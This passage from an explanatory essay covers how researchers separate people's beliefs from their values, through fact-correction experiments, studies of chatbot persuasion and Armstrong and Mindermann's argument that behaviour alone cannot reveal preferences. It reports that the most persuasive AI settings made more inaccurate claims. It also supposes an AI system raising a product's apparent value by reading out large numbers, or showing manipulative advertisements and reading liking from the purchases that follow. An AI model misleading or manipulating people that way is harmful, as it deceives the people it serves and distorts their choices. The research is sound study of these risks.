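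The same trick works in general. Let p be the probability that a person gives to some state of the world, and u the value of an outcome in that state. If we replace p with a different probability q, and u with p × u / q, the product of probability and value is unchanged, so the new beliefs and values predict exactly the same choices. An observer can sometimes tell that values depend on the state, as when a person prefers an umbrella to an ice cream in the rain and the reverse in the sun. But the observer can't tell from those choices whether everything matters half as much to the person when it rains.

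Ben's tick is ambiguous in the same way. It would also fit a man who agrees with Ana that 35% would reoffend after rehabilitation, but who counts a crime as −157 instead of −100 if the city could have kept the offender in prison. Both men value rehabilitation at −55.

### Correcting the facts

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by changing what people believe. They give a fact to a random half of their participants and then ask everyone about the policy. The two halves should start with similar values, so any sizeable difference between their answers comes from the information. Ben would change his answer after learning that the figure is 35%, while the man who already believed it would keep his.

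Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, ran experiments like this in the United States. Some participants learned that the crime rate had been falling, or how little of the federal budget went to foreign aid. These facts significantly influenced people's political judgements, and Gilens concluded that many Americans would have held different views if they had known such facts. The influence was greatest among people who knew the most about politics in general. Earlier researchers had used general knowledge to measure how well informed people were, so they missed the effect of not knowing a particular fact.

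Later experiments had more mixed results. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) surveyed about 4,000 Americans online. Half of them first used interactive pages that showed where they stood in the income distribution and what they would earn if incomes had grown equally since 1980. The pages also showed that the economy had grown strongly when top tax rates were high, and that very few people leave estates large enough to owe estate tax.

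| Opinion | Without the information | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10 points |
| Average tax rate the richest 1% should pay | 30.2% | +0.9 points |
| Raise income taxes on millionaires | 74% | +5 points |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69% | +3 points |
| Raise the estate tax | 17% | +36 points |

People became much more concerned about inequality, but they hardly changed their minds about most of the policies that might reduce it. Support for food stamps did not rise significantly. The estate tax was the exception, apparently because people had been very wrong about how many estates pay it. Correcting that mistake was not the only cause, since support rose by about half, instead of more than doubling, when Kuziemko and colleagues presented the fact in a purely clinical way. The change seems to have partly lasted, with 58% of the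 effect remaining a month later, although only 145 of the 1,039 people in that round of the survey came back for the follow-up.

Immigration has been the most popular subject for this kind of experiment. The political scientist John Sides writes on Good Authority, a political science site, that Americans in one study put the foreign-born share of the population at 28% when it was 12%. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) describes seven experiments over 11 years that tested whether correcting such beliefs changes attitudes. In one of them, Sides reports in *Americans vastly overestimate the number of immigrants* (2018), people's estimates fell by 6 points after they saw the right figure, and by 11 points if the researchers explicitly corrected them. But people's attitudes about the consequences of immigration and how much of it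 there should be did not consistently change.

Correcting beliefs about immigrants themselves may change attitudes more than correcting beliefs about their number. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* (2020) describes an experiment in which half of the participants learned the correct answers to five questions, including how many immigrants are unemployed or in prison. They became more supportive of legal immigrants and less likely to say that immigration had done the country more harm than good. But Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, gave Americans correct information about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare and found little effect. In the working-paper version, they name one notable exception to this pattern in earlier research, a 2020 study by Ingar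 Haaland and Christopher Roth. Support for immigration rose when Haaland and Roth told people about research that found a large wave of immigration did not harm local workers.

*Immigration is difficult* suggests that telling people how hard it is to immigrate legally is more promising than challenging sceptics' beliefs about how many immigrants there are or what effects they have. Most Americans apparently know very little about the process. If so, they are more like the resident with no figure in mind than like Ben, and researchers can give them the missing information without first having to correct a false belief.

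Correcting a politician's false claim can also leave people's opinions of the politician unchanged. In 2019 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues published two experiments from the 2016 American presidential campaign. In one, people read Donald Trump's claim that crime was rising, and some also read a fact-check with official statistics showing that crime had fallen over the long term. The fact-check made people's beliefs about crime more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how favourably they viewed him.

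### When beliefs change and preferences do not

The simplest explanation is that the fact did not matter to the person. Someone who opposes immigration because she is worried about wages in her town may be just as worried after learning that immigrants make up 12% of the population instead of 28%. A voter may support a candidate for his promises on taxes and regard a false claim about crime as ordinary campaigning. In these cases the preference did not depend on the false belief, and the researcher has learned something about the person's values.

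A person can also care about a fact but hold another belief that keeps it from affecting her choice. Someone who has just learned how unequal incomes are may want the poor to have more, but if she expects politicians to waste the money, she won't find a higher tax any more attractive. Kuziemko and colleagues found evidence for this. In their sample, 89% agreed that politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their largest donors, and reading the pages about inequality lowered trust in government further. In a follow-up experiment, they lowered people's trust by first asking them about topics such as lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. Views on the extent of poverty did not change significantly, but support fell for every anti-poverty programme except the minimum wage, which employers pay. In another follow-up, people saw what food stamps and the minimum wage provide to a poor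 family, and their support for most of the programmes rose. So it would have been a mistake to conclude from the main experiment that Americans did not care about inequality.

People may also have more than one reason for their view. Suppose a woman expects immigration to lower wages, raise crime and increase welfare costs. She values each of these harms at −10 and the benefits of immigration at 12, so immigration is worth −18 to her. If a researcher convinces her that one of the harms isn't real, immigration is worth −8 to her and she still opposes it. Correcting a second belief brings the total to 2 and changes her mind. Three researchers who each corrected a different belief in separate experiments would all find no effect on whether she opposed immigration. They might conclude that none of the facts mattered, even though each one changed how much she valued it.

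A less charitable explanation is that the reason people give is not their real one. Rovelo and colleagues attribute the muted effect of their correction to motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts", in which people who lose one justification turn to another. A woman who says her objection was never really about welfare could be inventing a new reason or mentioning one she had all along. Researchers could better tell which if they asked people for all their reasons before correcting any of them, but they would still have to treat the answers with caution, since people in the choice blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made.

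Finally, people may not have believed what they told the researcher. Some partisans give whichever answer makes their side look good. In 2015 John Bullock and colleagues reported that paying Americans for correct answers to factual questions about politics shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. The gap shrank further when they also paid people for admitting that they did not know. People can also answer insincerely after a correction. If Ben says 55% to show his contempt for rehabilitation, and a minute later repeats the 35% that the survey has just given him, his answer has changed by 20 points but his belief may not have changed. If it hasn't, there is no reason to expect his preference to change.

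### Beliefs that follow from values

The formula treats beliefs and values as separate, but what people value can influence what they accept as fact. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto reported in 2013 that people who thought capital punishment was wrong in itself also tended to think it did little good, for example as a deterrent. They might have opposed it because they had concluded that it didn't work, so the researchers had people read essays that discussed whether capital punishment was morally right without mentioning its effects. People whose moral views changed also changed their beliefs about how much good and harm it did.

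In another experiment on capital punishment, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents summaries of two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and afterwards both said they held their original view more strongly.

It can be reasonable for people to trust evidence more when it fits what they already believe. Someone who has read 20 good studies that find a deterrent effect should suspect a flaw in the next one if it finds none. Becoming more confident after reading one study on each side is harder to justify, but it may be rare. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran larger experiments on capital punishment, gun control and the minimum wage, and found no sign that people's views moved away from evidence that contradicted them. Values seem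 to influence what people believe without preventing evidence from changing their minds.

This affects how the city should interpret Ben's answer. He says he opposes rehabilitation because it raises reoffending, but he may believe it does only because he wants offenders to suffer and would find it uncomfortable if a softer policy worked better. His final values would then resemble Dora's, even though he would describe his beliefs and reasons as someone who cares only about reoffending would. If the city convinced him of the 35% figure, he would probably find another objection.

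To check, the city could ask Ben which policy he would fund if he were wrong and rehabilitation cut reoffending to 35%. If he still wants longer sentences, he must care about something besides reoffending. The question also helps with the identification problem, because it fixes the probability and leaves only the value to vary. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, discuss questions like this as a way to improve the ratings that developers use to train AI models. They consider it a real but partial improvement, because a person's existing beliefs can still influence the answer. Ben might agree to suppose that rehabilitation works and then answer as if it didn't. Kazeev and Phan would rather judge an AI model's accuracy by testing its claims and forecasts against reality than by asking whether raters approve of them.

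### Chatbots that change people's minds

Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. If chatbots gave people the facts they lack, their opinions might match their values more closely. Chatbots can change people's opinions, but the evidence that they improve them is much weaker so far.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models. The model tried to persuade them to adopt a position the researchers had set in advance, and participants rated how far they agreed with a statement before and after the conversation. The researchers compared eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The most effective was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6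 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' claims, using another AI model that could search the web. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was instructed to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies.

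From these results, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average in the experiments was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The more persuasive chatbot would therefore make about seven false claims per conversation instead of one, and between 15 and 16 true ones instead of fewer than five. A person who talked to it could come away knowing more true things and believing more false things than someone who had talked to an ordinary chatbot.

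The false claims do not seem to explain why the conversations persuade people. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. They also told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive, but this test was fairly weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. False claims would still be a concern if they were as persuasive as true ones.

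In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models compete with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so people had to take in more than two claims a minute. When the researchers limited the models to messages of human length at human speed, the number of claims fell to about 12 and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

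Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Thirteen averages are not many, but participants' answers also suggest that the number of claims mattered more than their accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be a heuristic like pricing a bet by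 its prize.

Suppose Ben favours rehabilitation after talking to a chatbot. He may have learned the correct figure of 35%, accepted an invented figure of 10%, or given in to the sheer number of arguments. Or the chatbot may have reminded him of something he values, such as a prisoner's children. A researcher who records only his opinion before and after the conversation will see the same change in every case.

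Checking the claims would catch the invented figure, but a chatbot can mislead Ben without saying anything false. If six sound studies found that rehabilitation works and four found that it backfires, a chatbot arguing for rehabilitation could describe only the six, and one arguing against it only the four. Every claim in both conversations would be accurate, yet Ben might leave them with opposite opinions. The models in these experiments argued for whatever position the researchers assigned, so the direction in which people's opinions moved reflects that assignment. To find out whether people had become better informed, researchers would have to test their knowledge afterwards and see whether their new opinions survived the best arguments on the other side, which is closer to what happens in a deliberative poll.

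Most of the effect also disappears. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the 2026 experiments, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The fading is hard to interpret because people forget true claims as well as false ones. If Ben has gone back to supporting longer sentences by the autumn, he may have seen through a bad argument or forgotten the one figure that would have led him to the policy he wants.

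## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Ben's tick and the coin bets in Kőszegi and Rabin's example could each reflect either a false belief or an unusual value. Watching more of what the person does can't settle such cases on its own. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could attribute any values at all to her, unless he also assumed something about how she makes mistakes.

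Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out a reward function, a set of scores for actions that represents what the person values. (In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply the scores and the program looks for behaviour that scores highly.) *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the method's success in predicting expert drivers' paths and guiding self-driving cars through unfamiliar surroundings. Finding the expert's real aims hardly matters for a car that only has to drive as an expert would, but it matters a great deal when the purpose is to find out what someone wants.

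### A planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns R into behaviour and includes her reasoning, habits and biases. The result, p(R), is her policy, a complete list of what she would do in each situation. At best, an observer can learn the policy, and he then has to infer p and R from it. Any pair that produces the policy fits everything he has seen.

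Suppose the resident may receive either of two forms about young offenders, one that calls the offender a "child" and one that calls him an "individual under the age of 18". She would always tick "rehabilitation" on the first and "longer sentences" on the second. These two responses make up her whole policy, since the example has only two situations and two actions.

One plausible explanation is that she values rehabilitation for young offenders, but the formal wording makes her forget how young they are. Her reward function then gives rehabilitation 1 and longer sentences 0 on both forms. Her planner picks the option with the higher score on the "child" form and the one with the lower score on the formal form.

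But we could have started with any other reward function, even one that rewards her only for ticking the left-hand box, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and returns the policy she follows. This is the whole proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, of the paper's first theorem. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

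They also describe three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any behaviour but explain nothing. Here they are for the resident, below the plausible explanation:

| Explanation | "Child" form: rehabilitation | "Child" form: longer sentences | Formal form: rehabilitation | Formal form: longer sentences | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | picks the higher score on the "child" form and the lower on the formal one |
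| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ignores the scores and ticks what she ticks |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | picks the higher score |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | picks the lower score |

Under the indifferent explanation, she values nothing and her answers are just things she does. Under the greedy explanation, whatever she does gets a score of 1, so she can never make a mistake. The anti-greedy explanation reverses both parts of the greedy one, so she always does what she values least.

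This reversal works on any pair. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the reversed pair produces exactly the same behaviour. If we reverse the plausible explanation, rehabilitation scores −1 and longer sentences score 0 on both forms, and the planner picks the lower-scoring option on the "child" form and the higher-scoring one on the formal form. Under this explanation, she wants longer sentences for young offenders, but the word "child" misleads her. That isn't absurd, and a defence lawyer and a prosecutor could easily disagree about which of the two explanations is right.

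A city that wanted to serve her would fund rehabilitation on one reading and longer sentences on the other. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how far short the city could fall. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1 and the city funds rehabilitation with probability q. If she scores rehabilitation at −1 and longer sentences at 1, the city falls short of the best policy by 2q on average. If her scores are reversed, it falls short by 2(1 − q). One of these is always at least 1, which is half of the worst possible shortfall, so the city can't guarantee a better result than tossing a coin would give.

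### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually favour the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Both theories predict the same experimental results, so someone who starts out thinking general relativity a million times more likely should still think so after any number of experiments. The choice makes no practical difference, because she could use either theory to predict an orbit. Two explanations of a person's behaviour also keep their relative probabilities if they make the same predictions, but the choice between them does matter, because an AI system that acted on the values in one explanation would do different things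 from a system that acted on the values in the other.

A reader commenting on the post imagines two AI systems that can both predict everything a person does. One concludes that the person really wants to drink less coffee and fails because of some weakness. The other infers that anyone who tried heroin would probably want more of it, and concludes that not taking heroin is the mistake.

Simplicity gives little reason to reject the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the shortest program for a woman's whole policy is a million characters long. A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for her policy if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. If that instruction takes 100 characters, no compatible pair can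 be shorter than 999,900. A degenerate pair needs only the policy and a few more lines, such as "give 1 to whatever she does". If those lines also take 100 characters, the degenerate pair is at most 200 characters longer than the simplest compatible pair.

So simplicity favours the plausible explanation only if that explanation is about as short as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it is, because it has to describe her biases in detail, such as exactly how far an irrelevant number shifts the price she would pay for each product. They also point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple rule for separating values from mistakes.

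The theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour needs no special conditions. The result that degenerate pairs are among the simplest is proved only for programming languages that can express operations such as "pick the highest score" briefly. The last part of the argument, that the plausible explanation is much longer, is a conjecture supported only by informal arguments. When the paper was under review at NeurIPS, one reviewer objected that the draft assumed this without justifying it, but found the later explanation convincing. Another complained that a paper about human behaviour had no human data.

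Which explanation is simplest also depends on the language used to write it. Someone could design a language in which the plausible explanation is the single character "0" and every other explanation is enormously long. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that express the same explanation differ by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as we like, depending on the languages. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so there is no neutral way to say which explanation is simplest.

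Some critics think the plausible explanation may be the shortest. If people have something like goals and a process for pursuing them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may contain both. The degenerate pairs are built from that program, so they would be slightly longer. When length is converted into probability in the usual way, each extra binary digit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra digits make it about a thousand times less likely. Critics add that an argument similar to the one they dispute would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the starting conditions of the universe, since physicists could always say that the law is "whatever happens, happens".

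This objection makes it more plausible that simplicity can rule out the indifferent and greedy explanations, but it doesn't help with the reversed pair. "Pick the highest" and "pick the lowest" are equally short, and there is no reason to score rehabilitation as positive and longer sentences as negative rather than the other way round, so a rule that favours short programs can't decide between the defence lawyer and the prosecutor.

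Other measures of complexity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent explanation among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows an explanation that uses the indifferent pair for half of the person's life and the greedy pair for the other half.

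### A $25 keyboard

Armstrong has also worked through an example based on the anchoring experiments with social security numbers. Imagine that people value a cordless keyboard at $25, and that their answers vary randomly around this with a standard deviation of $5. If they first hear a number, their answers shift a quarter of the way towards it:

answer = ¾ × $25 + ¼ × number heard + random error

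The last two digits of social security numbers average about 50, so the average answer is $18.75 + $12.50 = $31.25.

The data soon rule out the simple theory that people value the keyboard at $25 and make only random errors. With 100 answers, random error with a standard deviation of $5 would typically shift the average by about 50 cents, but the average is $6.25 too high. The offers also rise with the number people hear. People who hear 10 offer $21.25 on average, and people who hear 90 offer $41.25.

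Two theories remain. In the first, people value the keyboard at $25 and their planner has an anchoring bias. In the second, their planner has no bias, and they value the keyboard at three quarters of $25 plus a quarter of the last number they heard. Both theories use the same formula and the same random error, and differ only in whether the formula belongs to the planner or the reward function. They are therefore about equally complex and make the same prediction for every number people might hear.

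Suppose the keyboard costs $35 and a woman who has just heard 90 wants to buy it. The biased-planner theory implies that she would lose $10 by buying it, so a good adviser would warn her. The odd-value theory implies that she would gain $6.25, so the adviser should keep quiet. An AI system that acted on the odd-value theory could, by that theory, make the keyboard more valuable to her by reading out large numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a more realistic version, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products.

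We could choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well by requiring planners to be simpler than reward functions, or the reverse. If planners have to be simple, anchoring counts as a strange preference. If reward functions have to be simple, anchoring correctly counts as a bias, but Armstrong points out that people also have complicated tastes in food and music, so the same rule might treat someone's love of late Beethoven as a bias.

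### Agreeing on what counts as a mistake

Almost everyone would say that the biased-planner theory is right about the keyboard. Armstrong and Mindermann think this agreement suggests that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could learn them from behaviour alone. For the keyboard, it would be enough to assume that an unrelated number affects only the planner, and not what the product is worth to the buyer. We could then use data on how strongly answers follow the number to estimate the size of the bias, and subtract it to get back to $25.

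This works well where people agree, but they often don't. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky (1974) on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard rule of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People also disagree about refusing a vaccine because it might kill a child, which Baron considers a bias and some parents consider a matter of principle. If a program learned its normative assumptions from the majority, it would treat the minority's principles as errors.

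A different assumption is that practice makes people better at getting what they want. In a comment on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a reader imagines a small child given a cupcake and a cricket. At first she puts the cricket in her mouth and cries. By the fiftieth time, she reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If we assume that she is learning, we can infer that she prefers the cupcake without assuming that she was ever perfectly rational. This inference seems right, but someone who tries heroin may also take it more and more reliably, and under the same assumption we would infer that he had wanted heroin all along.

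These assumptions don't have to be perfect to be useful. Most are much weaker than the assumption that people always choose what is best for them, which economists often make when they infer preferences from purchases.

### What people say and how their brains work

People also talk about their own mistakes. The woman with the keyboard may say the next day that she paid far too much because she had a big number in her head. Her remark seems to be direct evidence for the biased-planner theory.

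But talking is behaviour too, so it is part of her policy. A planner that ignores rewards can produce the words "I paid too much" as easily as it produces the purchase. To count her remark as evidence about her values, we have to assume that she is sincere and that she knows why she acted. The choice blindness experiments are a reason to doubt the second assumption. Still, it is a modest assumption that people are usually right about their clear regrets, and it would rule out the degenerate explanations. It would not settle the case of the young offenders if the resident regretted each answer whenever she read the other form.

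Reflection has a similar problem. If she thinks about the two forms for an hour and decides she wants rehabilitation on both, we learn her values only if the hour improved her judgement. On the prosecutor's theory, she may have chosen rehabilitation only because she spent the hour thinking about the word "child".

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think that she has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the better cards. The two goals are exact opposites on this hand, yet they lead to the same call. Perhaps we could look instead at the process that produces her behaviour.

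If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to find out which of two versions she is. One version calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. We couldn't distinguish them by her action alone. But reading the code works only if we know that the variable named as her chance of winning really represents it. Brains have no labelled variables, so a neuroscientist would first have to work out what each pattern of activity means.

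Knowing an agent's whole mechanism may not be enough to identify its values either. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose entire program is to press one button until somebody outside presses a switch, and then press a second button. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a question to Armstrong that even a perfect model of a brain would be no help without a further function that extracts beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

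Some readers of Armstrong's post thought the button example proved very little. One said that a thermostat is more like a person than the agent is. Another asked what a retractable pen values, and suggested that the question doesn't apply. Armstrong replied that many human values we have not examined closely behave like the agent's, because considerations that may have nothing to do with value sway them. The critics are probably right that the agent has no values to find. But that does little to help someone studying the resident, because her view of young offenders may depend just as much on the wording.

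### Building in known biases

Much of the research avoids the general problem by assuming a particular kind of mistake in advance. The most common assumption is noisy rationality, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones, as in the logistic choice model. This assumption works badly when people make the same mistake repeatedly.

Suppose a woman sets off each evening for a salad café six minutes away and passes a doughnut shop after three. The salad is worth 12 to her and the doughnut 6. She is a hyperbolic discounter, which means that the pull of a reward rises steeply as it gets close. If a reward d minutes away feels worth its value divided by (1 + d), then:

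| | Doughnut | Salad | What she intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 6/4 = 1.5 | 12/7 ≈ 1.7 | salad |
| At the doughnut shop | 6/1 = 6 | 12/4 = 3 | doughnut |

Suppose a woman leaves home intending to eat a salad but eats a doughnut instead. An observer who allows only for random slips might treat one such evening as a slip. If this happens fifty evenings in a row, the observer will conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

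In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built programs that can reach the other conclusion. The programs allow for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs, and estimate a person's biases and preferences together. A program that allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain the woman's route even if she values the salad more, because she may give in at the door. If on other evenings she takes a longer route to avoid the shop, the program can infer that she knows her own weakness. When Evans and colleagues showed people the same kinds of choices, the people also explained them by systematic errors, and allowed for those errors when judging what someone preferred.

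This is an improvement, but the program treats giving in at the door as a mistake only because its designers put the hyperbolic formula into the planner. The same walk would fit a woman who plans perfectly and values a doughnut more when she can smell it. Many people would reject that explanation, but smell is at least part of why people enjoy food. The program can also correct only for biases its designers thought of. If she went into the doughnut shop because a friend worked there, the program would have to attribute the visit to hunger or weakness of will.

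### Learning biases from data

Researchers could let a program learn the planner from examples instead of listing biases by hand. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, using simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness. They still needed some assumption. In one version, the program learned the planner from behaviour in tasks with known rewards, then applied it to tasks with unknown rewards. In another, it started with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour.

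Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was small compared with the loss from using a neural network to imitate planning instead of an exact method. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, take the lesson to be that general biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also relies on tasks with known rewards, and accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour alone is not enough. We can easily apply the idea to the keyboard by offering people a voucher they can exchange for exactly $25, reading them a number, and asking what they would pay for the voucher. We know what the voucher is worth to them, so any shift towards the number comes from the planner. If the shift is a quarter, we can subtract the same amount from their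 answers about keyboards.

We would have to assume that people make the same errors about vouchers as about keyboards. They almost certainly don't, because anyone can see that a $25 voucher is worth $25, and the number can influence a price much more when people are unsure of it. People are often least likely to be confused in the tasks where an observer can be most confident about their values. Oprea's riskless mirrors are another test with known values, and he and his critics still disagree about how much they show about lotteries.

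A newer approach is to ask for more evidence where the first evidence is likely to be poor. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who teach a robot by demonstration but pay more attention to some features of the task than to others. For example, a person may carefully show the robot how to keep a cup upright but forget to steer it away from a laptop. Most methods would treat both parts of the demonstration as equally good evidence and infer that the person doesn't care about the laptop. The paper's method has a separate setting for each feature that represents how closely the person's behaviour follows their values. It then draws their attention to a neglected feature and asks for another demonstration. It assumes that the person's values stay the same and only their attention changes.

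That seems safe with a laptop, since nobody wants coffee on it, but less safe with constructed preferences, because prompting the resident to think about victims could itself change how much weight the resident gives them.

### When the model of error is slightly wrong

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model distorts the inferred values. If a 99% accurate model gave nearly correct values, the impossibility result would matter little to anyone with a good psychological model of error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that psychological findings and machine learning can both make models of behaviour more accurate, but raises the question of whether slight errors in the model could still lead to large errors in the inferred reward function.

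Some errors in the model are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who models a person as noisily rational can be completely wrong about how noisy her choices are and still correctly rank the ways she could behave. As in the logistic choice model, the mistake only rescales her values without changing their order.

Hong and colleagues found both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic one is a proof that, in tasks with a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in a model of a person's behaviour can lead to a very large error in her inferred values. Their proof places all the model's errors at exactly the actions that the observer happened to see, which they think is unlikely in practice.

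For the optimists, they showed that the error stays small if behaviour responds to values in a sufficiently orderly way. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her must never lead her to choose vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most:

(2/c) × average divergence between the model's predictions and the person's behaviour

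c measures how strongly the condition holds. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves this limit. A more accurate model of human psychology would then reliably bring us closer to people's values. Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases and real people's play in a game about landing a spacecraft, and found that small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the inferred rewards. They acknowledge that even some simple navigation tasks violate the condition, and their proof assumes that a single set of values fits the data best.

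Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, drop that assumption and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two rank all ways of behaving in the same order, 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated, and 1 means their orders are opposite. They prove that if the observer is wrong by any amount about how much a person discounts the future, the distance between her true reward function and the inferred one can be about 0.5.

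Suppose a woman can take a job now or train for a year first. The job is worth 10 to her. Training is worth nothing this year and 12 next year. She multiplies next year's rewards by 0.90, so training is worth 10.8 to her today, and she usually chooses it. An observer knows what the job is worth to her and can tell from how often she chooses training that it is worth 10.8 to her today. But he thinks she multiplies next year's rewards by 0.91.

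Many reward functions now fit what he sees. One assigns training a reward of 0 this year and 11.87 next year, which is nearly right. Another assigns it −910.12 this year and 1,012 next year, since −910.12 + 0.91 × 1,012 = 10.8. If an adviser used this second reward function with her true discount of 0.90, the adviser would value training at only 0.68 and tell her to take the job. The mistake of 0.01 in the discount reverses the advice because it is multiplied by 1,012. Published estimates of how much people discount the future differ by far more than 0.01.

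Something similar happens if the observer is slightly wrong about the consequences of her actions. He can raise the value of one outcome and lower that of another so that the changes cancel out under his probabilities but not under the correct ones. This resembles Aumann's man betting on his wife's operation, except that the observer's mistake can be tiny.

Small errors in measuring behaviour can be just as damaging. A person who picks A 50.1% of the time and a person who picks it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that setting a fixed overall size for the reward function doesn't exclude people who barely care which option they get. A reward function can contain very large numbers that cancel out, like the ones in the training example, and still give the two choices almost equal value.

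These are worst cases. In the example, the advice is reversed only if the observer thinks training will be worth more than 80 next year, when it will be worth 12. If he ruled out any amount above 20, his mistake about the discount would change the value of training by no more than 0.2, and he would still tell her to train. Skalse and Abate agree that excluding strange reward functions may avoid some of their results. But the observer has to be sure that he isn't excluding the true one, and he can't learn from her behaviour which values are too strange for her to hold.

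## Reconstructing preferences by removing mistakes

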